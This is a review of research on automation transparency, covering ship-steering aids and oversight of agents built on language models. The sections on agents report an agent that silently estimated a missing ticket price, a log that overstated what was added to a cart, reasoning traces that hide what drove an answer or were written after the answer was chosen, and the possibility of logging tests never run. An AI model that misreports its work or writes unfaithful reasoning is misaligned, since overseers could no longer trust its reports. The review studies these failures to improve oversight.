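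It is not even certain that compliance rose. The 2025 paper gives two sets of figures for the earlier study:

| Turn advice followed | Earlier study, first set of figures | Earlier study, second set of figures | Experiment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All turns | 71% | 66% | 72% |
| Left turns | 63% | 48% | 61% |

According to the first set of figures, students followed left-turn advice slightly less often than before, and overall compliance hardly changed. According to the second set, they followed left-turn advice much more often than before.

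The two sets may come from different experiments, since Wickens and colleagues ran two. In the first, the aid considered only safety. In the second, it considered safety, efficiency and the collision rules, as the later version did. Pharmer and colleagues describe the earlier aid as considering safety and efficiency, which matches neither experiment. If they compared their students with those in the first experiment, the algorithm changed a great deal. If they used the second, the algorithm may have changed little, and more of the benefit would be due to the explanation.

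The evidence on safety is no clearer. When Caskade's turn advice was right, students who followed it passed an average of 61 pixels from the other ship, compared with 32 for those who rejected it. This shows that the advice was worth following, but not whether the explanation helped. The 2025 paper contradicts itself on the comparison with the earlier study, reporting first that safety improved and later that the distances were equivalent.

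Experimenters could easily test the explanation by giving two randomly chosen groups the same version of Caskade with the same scoring, and telling only one group about the factors.

### Confidence ratings during the task

The second experiment did have a control group. Half of the 56 students saw each recommendation with a percentage rating of Caskade's confidence that it was the best manoeuvre. The other half saw the recommendation alone. Both groups had already learned which factors Caskade used, so the experiment tested what the ratings added to that explanation. Caskade was also less reliable this time, with 24 of its 32 turn recommendations correct.

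| | With confidence ratings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct turn advice followed | 76% | 75% |
| Wrong turn advice followed | 61% | 51% |
| Miss distance when the turn advice was correct | 50 pixels | 48 pixels |
| Trust (10-point scale) | 7.2 | 8.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For correct advice, the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about three to one. The result for wrong advice is less certain, because each student saw only eight wrong recommendations. Students with ratings followed about 9 percentage points more of it, with a margin of error of roughly 17 points, so the ratings could have done some good or considerable harm.

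When Caskade gave wrong advice, students who followed it passed farther from the other ship (more than 55 pixels) than those who rejected it (about 21 pixels). The advised turns may have been safe but wrong because they broke the rules or wasted time, or the researchers may have mislabelled the results. In either case, the distances provide little evidence about whether the ratings protected students from Caskade's mistakes.

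Higher trust was loosely associated with higher compliance in both experiments. The correlation was 0.45 in the first, so differences in trust accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in compliance. In the second, it was 0.59 with ratings and 0.67 without.

### Harder problems, less compliance

Pharmer and colleagues defined a problem as hard when the ships would pass very close if nobody turned, because it is then difficult to see which direction is safer. They had expected students to rely on Caskade more for these problems. Students relied on it less:

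| Problem | Caskade correct | Confidence shown | Advice followed, both groups | Miss distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 9 | 75–80% | 81% | 50 pixels |
| Moderate | 8 of 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 47 pixels |
| Hard | 7 of 12 | 65–69% | 64% | 46 pixels |

The researchers explain the drop in compliance on hard problems by saying that students saw the aid fail on them and lost trust in it. But they measured trust only once, at the end, so they could not observe it falling on one kind of problem. Some of the drop was reasonable, because more of the advice on hard problems was wrong. Students also followed less of the *correct* advice on hard problems than on moderate ones. Lost trust could explain this, but so could uncertainty, because when left and right look almost equally good, a student's own judgment is close to a guess and will contradict the aid more often.

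The table also suggests that the ratings failed because they varied too little. They varied by only 15 percentage points, while Caskade's success rate varied by about 40. On easy problems, the aid was always right, but its confidence rating never exceeded 80 per cent. A student who saw 68 per cent on one problem and 76 on the next had little reason to treat them differently.

Better confidence ratings might not have helped students tell good advice from bad. In the Australian vehicle experiments, confidence labels that were accurate and varied much more did not help people do this either. Even on hard problems, Caskade was right more often than wrong, so a student with no opinion of their own should still have followed it. A low rating is useful only to someone who can check the advice, and the rating gave students no way to do that.

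### Before the task or during it

A briefing given in advance and a live display that changes with each situation support different kinds of knowledge. In the talk, van de Merwe distinguished a person's mental model, which is their understanding of how an agent performs in general, from their situation awareness, which includes what the agent is doing now. A briefing can build the mental model and takes no time during an encounter. A student can learn from it that the aid accounts for the collision rules, but not that the aid is wrong about the ship ahead. A live display could reveal that mistake, but only if the student has time to read it and it contains something the student can check.

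The collision-avoidance experiments do not establish whether the briefing or the confidence ratings work better. Pharmer and colleagues conclude that the briefing helped and the ratings did not, but only the test of the ratings had a proper control group. No participant saw the ratings without the briefing, so the briefing may already have supplied most of what the ratings could offer.

The students' results also do not contradict the navigators'. The navigators' display showed reasons, while the students' showed a single number. The researchers measured how well the navigators understood the reasons, but measured what the students did. The navigators also had training that the students lacked. Van de Merwe and colleagues found in their literature review that results seemed to vary with the task, but the form of transparency also differed between the navigators and the students.

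Pharmer and colleagues suggest showing the predicted result of each manoeuvre, or a simple comparison of how far apart the ships would pass. Students could try such a display in the same Caskade task, with the same aid and scoring. If it helped them reject bad advice where the confidence ratings had not, the difference would come from the form of transparency, not the task.

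## Software agents built on language models

The students with the ship-steering aid saw a single number beside its advice, whereas an agent built on a language model, a program that generates text, can give its user pages to read. These agents carry out requests by operating tools, for example by clicking through websites or by editing and running code. The model generates much of the text on the screen, including the explanation of what the agent has done and why. This text can be wrong, a problem that the older testbeds mostly lacked.

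### What these agents can show

| Display | Invented example | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before acting | "Find morning flights, pick the cheapest, pay" | Level 1, plus level 2 if it includes reasons |
| Running log of actions | "Searched London to Amsterdam, 14 May" | Level 1 |
| Written reasoning | "An early flight leaves time for delays" | Level 2, sometimes level 3 |
| Summary at the end | "Booked the 7:10 flight for £84" | Mostly level 1, plus level 2 if it lists assumptions |
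| Request for approval | "Pay £84? You cannot get a refund" | Level 1, plus level 3 if it includes consequences |

The SAT levels fit these agents loosely. The model describes an agent that a person follows as it works, but users of these agents often do something else and come back to a finished job. They then need to find out what happened, which none of the levels covers well.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions such as payments and deletions. A request for approval gives the user control as well as information, so any benefit may come from the control rather than the information.

 

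But Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that repeated requests can burden users, and that a request achieves little if the user lacks the context, time or expertise to judge it. The request may also come too late. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a web agent asked people before it placed an order but not when it chose between several acceptable options, which frustrated them.

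### Plans for everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people completed six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones. It wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both and some neither. All reported whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome.

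A small pilot group had rated three of the tasks as riskier than the others. The trust figures below come from the 127 people who could not edit the plan. The other figures measure how often the task ended correctly.

| Task | Risk | Plan | Trusted the plan | No involvement | Could edit plan | Could correct actions | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | High | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
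| Pay a credit card | High | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | High | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | Low | Correct | 95% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Low | Correct | 86% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Low | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Across the tasks, people trusted 87 per cent of the correct plans and the same share of the flawed ones. Some of the trust in flawed plans was reasonable, because a flawed plan could still work, as the credit card payments show. But the currency plan never worked without editing, and 84 per cent of people still trusted it. The plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them.

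The effect of involvement depended on the task. Editing plans fixed a few of the currency exchanges but introduced errors into some correct alarm plans. Correcting actions helped with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Control seems to have helped people when there was a mistake they could recognise and fix at that stage.

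These differences cannot be attributed to risk, because every high-risk task had a flawed plan and every low-risk task had a correct one. The experiment also cannot show the effect of seeing a plan, because every participant saw one. Overall, involvement did not make people's trust in the plans or the outcomes more accurate. It increased their mental load, and He and colleagues report that it made participants less confident in their decisions.

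### Checking a log after the work is done

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its interface shows a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could step in at any time. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead, and only three of the six participants noticed. All participants had the log, so these results show how often people miss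 errors with it but not whether it helps.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished job. People caught 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. However, each summary was used with a different set of tasks, so the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to catch. People's explanations are more informative than this ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include a mistake such as a misread price.

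In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full log, linked each requirement to the evidence for it, and rotated the tasks so that every task was used with both interfaces. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Standard log | Log with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
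| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The checklist did not help people catch more errors. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent only because people rejected two fewer correct answers.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard log, people who accepted an answer were less confident when it was wrong, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the checklist, they were about equally confident either way. This finding rests on only 11 missed errors per interface, and the increase in confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 is only just distinguishable from chance. But it has a plausible cause, because the researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement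 got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not break these results down by task. Participants could also repeat the agent's search in their own browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several wanted a quicker way to check because they would not make that effort in everyday life.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the browser beside it while watching the agent live, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Separate displays may similarly have drawn the nuclear crews' attention away from the plant, which is one possible explanation for their results.

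### Hidden mistakes in code

Programmers can test an agent's work by running it, which might make oversight easier. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

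People readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. The share they fixed ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, although the interface was the same and both tasks involved writing a single Python function. These rates are rough because each task had about 12 people. Even so, two research teams that tested different displays on different functions could easily mistake a difference between the functions for a difference between the displays.

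The share of hidden defects fixed also rose with skill, from 17 per cent for beginners to 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for advanced programmers, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants' confidence was again a poor indicator of whether they had caught the hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one and rated their confidence, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent, while their average confidence barely changed. Either the feedback or the practice could explain the improvement.

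A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, an experiment that packs many agent errors into an hour will overestimate how alert people are when errors are rare.

Dissanayake and colleagues showed that a log entry can correctly record that the checks passed and still leave people satisfied with bad code. They did not vary the display, so their study cannot show whether a better log would have helped.

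### Can people follow the written reasoning?

Many current models generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some interfaces show it. According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to find errors in this reasoning complained that it was long and repetitive, and turned to web searches or their own knowledge to check it. Similarly, in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), the reasoning helped software practitioners only when they could keep up with it. One said that following an agent too closely made him "more of a maintainer of AI".

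Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested understanding more directly. They took reasoning texts that two models had written for school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one. Eighty people then answered 50 questions that asked which of four sentences, if removed, would change a marked later sentence.

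People were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Spending longer on a question did not help, nor did a scientific background or familiarity with AI. However, accuracy differed by model, at 38 per cent on texts from DeepSeek-R1 and 21 per cent on texts from Qwen-3.

The test is stricter than what most users need. In one example, the problem describes a runner who does 60-metre sprints, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was a sentence proposing to break the problem down step by step, because without it the model went on to something else. A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but after that sentence is deleted, the model can still get the number from the problem. A reader who chooses wrongly may still understand the argument well. The result shows that readers cannot predict how the model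 uses its text, but not that they would approve a wrong action. The study measured neither error detection nor confidence in an agent, and it covered only one kind of task.

### When the display is wrong about the agent

In the Australian vehicle task, the experimenters designed the graph to show the Recommender's calculation accurately, so a thunderstorm left out of the calculation was also missing from the graph. A language model asked to explain the same choice might mention the storm even though it had no effect on the choice, and a person who checked the explanation would then find nothing wrong.

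Logs can also be wrong. In the one failed pizza order, the log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Software can record clicks and commands exactly, but the model generates the description of what they achieved, and that description may be inaccurate.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what actually led to the answer. As Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, recount, earlier tests put a hint in the question, such as an expert's supposed answer. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it. Du and colleagues instead measured how much each step of the reasoning mattered. They restarted the model 50 times from the point before a step and 50 times from the point after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step *a*, which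 follows the text *s*, is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and Q is the chance after it. In one geometry problem, a sentence in which the model proposed to check its work changed nothing. A similar sentence later on, which led to the discovery of a sign error, raised the chance from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Other language models, when asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained for the task came close to that limit when the final answer was wrong, but not when it was right. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, since wrong answers are the ones people most need to catch. However, nobody tested whether human readers could do the same, and the evidence comes from maths problems and fairly small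 models, so it may not hold for the strongest agents.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes cases in which a model settled on its answer before writing most of its reasoning. One model, asked which of five runners was fastest, put a 97 per cent probability on its answer from the first step, then correctly calculated all their speeds. Another favoured the right answer to a physics question throughout, although its written calculation gave a speed of 0.5 metres per second instead of 1.58.

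The calculation about the runners did not produce the answer, but it is still a good argument for it, so someone who only has to accept or reject the answer can use it. The physics calculation, however, could lead a careful reader to reject a correct answer. A supervisor needs more than a good argument because they have to predict what the agent will do next, which requires knowing what its choices depend on.

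If people gain nothing from reading an agent's reasoning, the cause may therefore be inaccurate text rather than the task or the layout. The text's accuracy may also vary with the task. Du and colleagues found that responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that mattered to the answer, while responses to easier problems contained one less often. An experiment could therefore find that reasoning helps people more on hard tasks only because the text has more to do with the answer on those tasks.

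### Matching the display to the phase and the user

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers choose what an agent communicates, when, and through which sense. It recommends reasons and predictions while people are planning or uncertain, and short status cues while the agent is acting, especially when there is little time. People who know a task well should need only the status, while newcomers should need the reasons and predictions too. The interface would detect how well the person understood the situation, for example by tracking their eyes, and adjust accordingly.

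Their levels resemble those of the SAT model, but they put planned actions at level 3, whereas the SAT model puts proposed actions at level 1. A designer who follows the advice to show "level 3" during planning could therefore build quite different screens depending on which definition they use.

Several experiments bear on parts of the proposal, with mixed results:

- **Phase.** He and colleagues separated planning from execution, but they varied people's control and not the information on the screen.
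- **Time pressure.** The ship navigators took longer when the display included reasons, which supports the advice to keep it short. But in the Australian task the fuller screen still improved accuracy with a 12-second deadline, perhaps because it did the arithmetic.
- **Familiarity.** In one of the Australian experiments, the fuller screen improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad only after practice. That is the opposite of what one would expect if newcomers need the extra information most, although practice with a display is not the same as knowing the task.
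- **Detecting when people need more.** Li and colleagues cite factory studies in which eye movements tracked situation awareness. In the coding study, eye movements did not reliably show whether people would catch a defect.

To test the main idea, an experimenter would have to vary the information separately in each phase, with both new and experienced users. The proposal covers planning and execution but offers little help with checking finished work, which takes up much of the time people spend overseeing these agents.

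### One log, two tasks

Suppose an agent keeps the same kind of log for a traveller and a programmer, and makes one mistake for each:

| Log entry | Booking a trip | Editing code |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Selected the 7:10 flight on 14 May | Changed the function that totals a customer's bill |
| Reason | Cheapest morning flight | The total left out refunds |
| Result | Seat available for £84 | All tests passed |
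| Next step | Pay | Add the change to the live program |

The traveller wanted to fly on 15 May and can see the mistake at once, without knowing how the agent works. The programmer's new function also refunds charges that the customer had already cancelled, and the log does not show this. The tests passed, but none included a cancelled charge. To find the mistake, the programmer has to read the code or try it with a cancelled charge, and a beginner may not know how.

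The log has the same layout in both tasks, but it happens to include the detail that was wrong with the trip and leave out the one that was wrong with the code. An experimenter who compared people with and without this log would therefore probably find a benefit only for the trip. That result would not show that logs don't help with programming. If the log had read "Tested paid and refunded charges, but not cancelled ones", the programmer would have known where to look. If the trip entry had read "Selected the cheapest morning flight", without a date, the traveller might have paid for the wrong day.

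A more elaborate display might not solve this. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a display that turns a coding agent's log into a branching diagram, marks errors, and lets the user return to an earlier step and give new instructions. In one case, the marked errors were a search limit, an overlong command and an invalid request to a tool. Software can flag such failures automatically, but a bill with the wrong total produces no error message.

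The agent might also log "Tested cancelled charges" without having tested them. The programmer would then be worse off than with no entry, unless the log also included the exact commands the agent ran.

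## What the pooled studies show

Researchers have pooled experiments from many settings to find out whether transparency generally helps people, and their answers differ widely. In one average, transparency cuts errors by about one standard deviation, a very large benefit. In another, the gain from explanations is less than a tenth as large. The reviewers included different studies, compared different things and calculated their results differently.

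### Counting gains and losses

The first reviews described a handful of experiments in words. A 2017 report covered the early SAT experiments. In 2020, Bhaskara and two colleagues published a second review, which covered five experiments. They found signs that people use agents more accurately when they see more information, although performance did not rise steadily with each addition. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto also reviewed five experiments that year, including two from the Bhaskara review, and judged the evidence incomplete or inconclusive.

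Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely. They started with 1,714 database records and kept 17 peer-reviewed studies, leaving out technical reports such as the Army's account of its convoy experiments. Many studies gave too few statistics for the reviewers to calculate an average, so they compared the direction of the results for each kind of task:

| Task | Studies | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
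|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging proposals | 6 | More accurate use of advice in three of the four studies that scored it; decision times mixed | Measured in one study, with conflicting results | No change |
| Supervising | 5 | Better in two drone studies and with the nuclear component displays; worse with the nuclear agent's separate displays | Better or unchanged | Lower in three studies, higher in one |
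| Only watching | 6 | Measured in one study, no difference | Better in one squad-robot study | Lower in one study, more visual effort in another |

Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that transparency shows promise for people who judge proposals or supervise, without adding to their workload. They could not conclude the same for people who only watch, but five of the six studies of watching did not measure performance, so there is little evidence either way. The evidence on supervising is also limited, because the gains come from just two research groups.

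Counting results this way ignores how large each effect was and how precisely the experiment measured it. A very small experiment that misses a real benefit counts against transparency as much as a large experiment that finds no benefit.

Counting the studies that found a benefit can also miss ways in which performance got worse. The review lists better decisions in a study with the Recommender. That study is probably the 2021 vehicle experiment, in which people became worse at telling good advice from bad, according to Tatasciore and colleagues.

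### The dispute over the SAT model

Eight of the 17 studies used displays based on the SAT model, and researchers disagree about how well these experiments support it. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the model, summarised the Army's experiments in 2018 and reported consistent gains as agents became more transparent. The variety of the experiments helps their case in one respect, because if people do better with both a squad robot's icons and a planning agent's graphics, a designer has some reason to expect a gain from a third display.

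Skraaning and colleagues see the variety as a weakness. Because two "level 2" displays can contain different information, averaging their results will not show whether people need level 2. Researchers must therefore check that displays implement the model in the same way before they can test whether it predicts how people perform.

Skraaning and colleagues also find the results inconsistent. Performance sometimes rose as the model predicts, but sometimes did not follow the order of the levels. Trust rose convincingly in one squad-robot experiment, but only in some blocks of trials in the IMPACT experiment by Mercado and colleagues. Three of the publications did not report situation awareness, even though the model is built around it. Skraaning and colleagues consider the evidence on performance and trust stronger than the rest, but they still think it is premature to call the model validated.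 They would like experiments to include a display with no transparency.

They may be too harsh in calling the gains in situation awareness in the 2016 squad-robot experiment small. They print the gains as 0.6 to 0.7 in eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in scores the display accounts for. Values that high would be very large. If the printed figures are missing a zero, the true ones are 0.06 to 0.07, which researchers usually call medium.

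The two sides disagree more about what the results imply than about the results themselves. Chen and colleagues can reasonably say that people tended to do better with the fuller displays. But the experiments do not show that the model's levels are the right way to divide the information, or that a new display built to the same levels would help.

### One standard deviation or a tenth of one

The very large average comes from *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), which drew on 81 studies. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a thesis that Wickens co-advised, lists the meta-analysis's main results as effect sizes. An effect size usually expresses a difference in standard deviations, so that researchers can average studies with different scoring.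 If people average 20 errors with the old screen, with a standard deviation of 5, an effect of −0.99 means that they average about 15 with the new one.

| Effect of more transparency | Overall | Routine tasks | Recovery from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

The benefit was less than half as large when the automation failed as it was in routine tasks, although people most need to understand the automation when it fails. The overall figure for errors is very close to the figure for routine tasks. If the overall figure is a simple weighted average, failures made up only about 5 per cent of the weight, so a designer can learn little about failures from it.

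People's dependence on the automation rose most in the failure studies, where their errors also fell. The greater dependence would be worrying if people were following a system that had failed. The drop in errors suggests they weren't, but the studies that measured dependence may not be the ones that measured errors.

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) reached a much smaller figure after pooling 33 experiments in which people chose between set answers with an AI system's help, for example when classifying a medical image. People who saw the system's prediction and an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people who saw only the prediction by just 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

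The larger figure includes the benefit of the prediction as well as that of the explanation. Second-hand accounts can easily confuse the two. Short cites an earlier meta-analysis, by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), as finding that explanations improve performance. According to Haag, that meta-analysis found only a small and statistically non-significant gain when explanations were added to predictions.

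Even the average benefit of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias on criteria such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported all their results. The benefit was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, with the latter too small to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and its confidence interval just included zero.

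In her doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) took more care over which experiments to average. She accepted only randomised experiments that compared displays with and without particular types of information about the automation. Forty-six qualified, and 30 of them measured task performance. She separated displays that added one type of information from those that added two or more, so an experiment that added only the agent's reasons would not count as the same treatment as one that added reasons, predictions and uncertainty.

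One of the resulting analyses pooled ten experiments. Rajabiyazdi reports in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that they are not enough to conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no benefit, because ten experiments with scattered results can be consistent with a real average gain. Her assessment is not fully independent of the critique of the SAT evidence, because Jamieson, one of her mentors, co-wrote that critique.

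### Why the averages are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from what the fuller display adds. Short reports that Sargent and colleagues counted both introducing transparency and increasing it, and that the forms of transparency ranged from confidence ratings to the raw data behind a system's advice. Raw data can help people do the task whether or not they understand the agent. In the squad-robot pilot, the simplest display did not contain the answers to some of the questions, and a comparison like that can produce a huge effect. In Haag's comparison of AI help with and without explanations, both groups already had the prediction, so the explanation could add less.

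The reported size of an effect can also depend on how researchers calculate it. When everyone in an experiment uses both screens, researchers can divide the average gain by the standard deviation of people's scores or by the standard deviation of their individual gains. Suppose the fuller screen adds 5 points on average and scores have a standard deviation of 10. The first method gives an effect of 0.5. If the same people tend to do well with both screens, so that the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9, the gains vary much less than the scores. Their standard deviation is about 4.5, and the second method gives an effect of 1.1.

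Haag avoided this problem by excluding experiments in which the same people used several kinds of support. If Sargent and colleagues used the second method for some of their studies, that would explain part of their large average.

Missing results are another possible cause. Researchers may never publish an experiment that found nothing, or may write "not significant" without the numbers needed to include the result in a pooled analysis. Either omission makes the average too high. Rajabiyazdi lists incomplete and selective reporting as limitations of her analysis, and she had not yet checked for publication bias when she presented it. Haag checked for publication bias and found no sign of it.

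Haag's small figure is the best guide of the three for designers whose users already receive an AI system's answer to a classification problem. It applies poorly to supervising a robot or a power plant, because nobody in those 33 experiments had to notice a problem developing and step in.

### A small experiment that found nothing

Rajabiyazdi also ran her own experiment on industrial maintenance, which she describes in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, a talk on the thesis. In it, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of parts of a hydraulic system, such as a pump or a valve. For each part, they chose whether to leave it, expect to replace it, or replace it immediately. A machine-learning model made of decision trees gave them advice based on sensor data. Decision trees reach a conclusion through a series of tests, such as whether a reading is above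 a certain value.

One display showed a graph of how much each feature of the data had influenced the advice. Another listed the rules behind the advice. A hypothetical rule would be that the pump needs replacing if its pressure is below one value and its temperature is above another. The third display combined the graph and the rules. Every student used all three, in varying order, while Rajabiyazdi measured their reliance on the advice, trust, success at the task and workload. She found no evidence that presenting the model's reasons improved any of these.

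However, all three displays she lists gave some explanation. Comparing them can show whether rules work better than a graph, or whether two explanations work better than one, but not whether an explanation works better than none.

The experiment was also small. When 24 people each use two displays, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 standard deviations of their individual gains. A result of exactly zero would therefore be consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a moderate gain. An experiment of this size would detect a true benefit of 0.3 on this scale only about 30 per cent of the time, and a benefit of 0.09 about 7 per cent of the time.

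Evidence that the task matters has to come from the difference between the benefits in two tasks, not from a null result in one of them. This result and the gains in the Australian experiments therefore do not show that transparency helps people choose vehicles but not maintain pumps. Suppose one experiment finds a benefit of 0.50 in one task and a second finds 0.20 in another, each with a standard error of 0.20. Only the first benefit is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 0.30, with a margin of error of about 0.55, so the true benefits could easily be the same.

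### What to expect in a new setting

Someone who plans to build a transparent display for a new setting needs to know more than the average benefit. If transparency helps a great deal in some settings and does harm in others, the average can be positive and still be a poor forecast. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in a new, comparable setting is expected to fall:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

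The mean is the average effect across the studies, and SE is its standard error, which measures how uncertain that average is. Tau (τ) is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings, excluding the variation expected from chance. The multiplier t depends on the number of studies and is about 2.31 for ten studies.

Take an invented set of ten studies with a mean of 0.30, a standard error of 0.15 and a τ of 0.40:

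√(0.40² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.427

0.30 ± 2.31 × 0.427 ≈ −0.69 to 1.29

The average benefit is probably above zero, since the mean is twice its standard error. However, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.64, so it would narrowly miss significance in a strict test. In a new setting, the effect could be anything from a considerable loss to a very large gain, with about a one in four chance of a loss.

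More studies would make the average more precise but would not narrow the prediction interval much, because the true effects differ between settings. With 100 studies and the same spread of true effects, the standard error would shrink to about 0.05, but the interval would still run from −0.50 to 1.10.

By the same calculation, Haag's results appear to vary widely around their average of 0.09. A rough estimate from the published figures, which treats all 68 comparisons as equally precise, gives an interval from about −0.35 to 0.53. Haag found that five comparisons accounted for most of the variation. Without them, the average hardly changes, but the rough interval shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.3.

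Removing those five has little effect on the estimated average. But they may be the most useful ones to study for finding out whether benefits carry over to other tasks and environments, because while some may be flukes, others may come from tasks or displays in which explanations help or harm people far more than usual.

Prediction intervals also have limits. An estimate of τ from only ten studies is imprecise, and the interval applies only to settings like those already studied. An interval based on students choosing vehicles would not apply to a reactor control room. Finally, τ does not separate the possible causes of the variation in effects, because it reflects every real difference between the studies, including their tasks, displays, participants and scoring.

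### Why sorting studies by task is not enough

Rajabiyazdi sorted her ten studies into groups to compare their averages. Sorting them by whether people did one job, two jobs or more at once gave groups of two, two and six. Sorting them by the level of skill required gave groups of one, eight and one. A group of one cannot show how much results vary within it, so nobody can tell whether its result is typical.

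Splitting the studies into groups of two and six is not much better. If the studies varied as much as in the invented example, the two groups' averages would have to differ by about 0.76, two and a half times the average benefit, to rule out chance.

Larger groups of studies would solve this problem but would not separate the effect of the task from the effect of the interface. Three of the six watching studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues used the squad robot. Ten more experiments with that robot would make the group's average more precise, but the average would still depend on the robot's display.

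Grouping the results by kind of explanation has the same weakness in reverse, because the tasks then differ from group to group. Haag found a benefit of 0.11 for explanations that show which factors influenced a prediction, 0.07 for those that show similar examples, and −0.02 for those that show what would have to change for the prediction to be different. The differences were not statistically significant, and Haag concluded that the kind of explanation does not systematically affect performance. This conclusion is too strong, because the difference between 0.11 and −0.02 has a margin of error of about 0.25, which means one kind could be considerably better than the other.

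Haag suggests that the match between explanation and task matters more than the kind of explanation. This idea comes from cognitive fit theory, the view that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the problem. In one of Haag's examples, people performed better with a simple explanation of why a model had classified a medical image as it did than with more elaborate explanations. In another, similar explanations sometimes led people to make worse investment decisions. The theory could explain both results, but so could many other differences between the two studies. Haag did not group the studies by how well the explanation suited the task, so the meta-analysis does not test the theory.

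Experiments that vary the environment do not always give the same result either. Short discusses four that varied both the agent's reliability and its transparency. Two, one with uncrewed vehicles and one in which people monitored a team of soldiers, found no interaction between these factors. Gegoff and colleagues found that the screen with more information helped more when the agent was less reliable. In the fourth, a conference paper on coffee manufacturing, reliability had a larger effect on trust when people saw more information.

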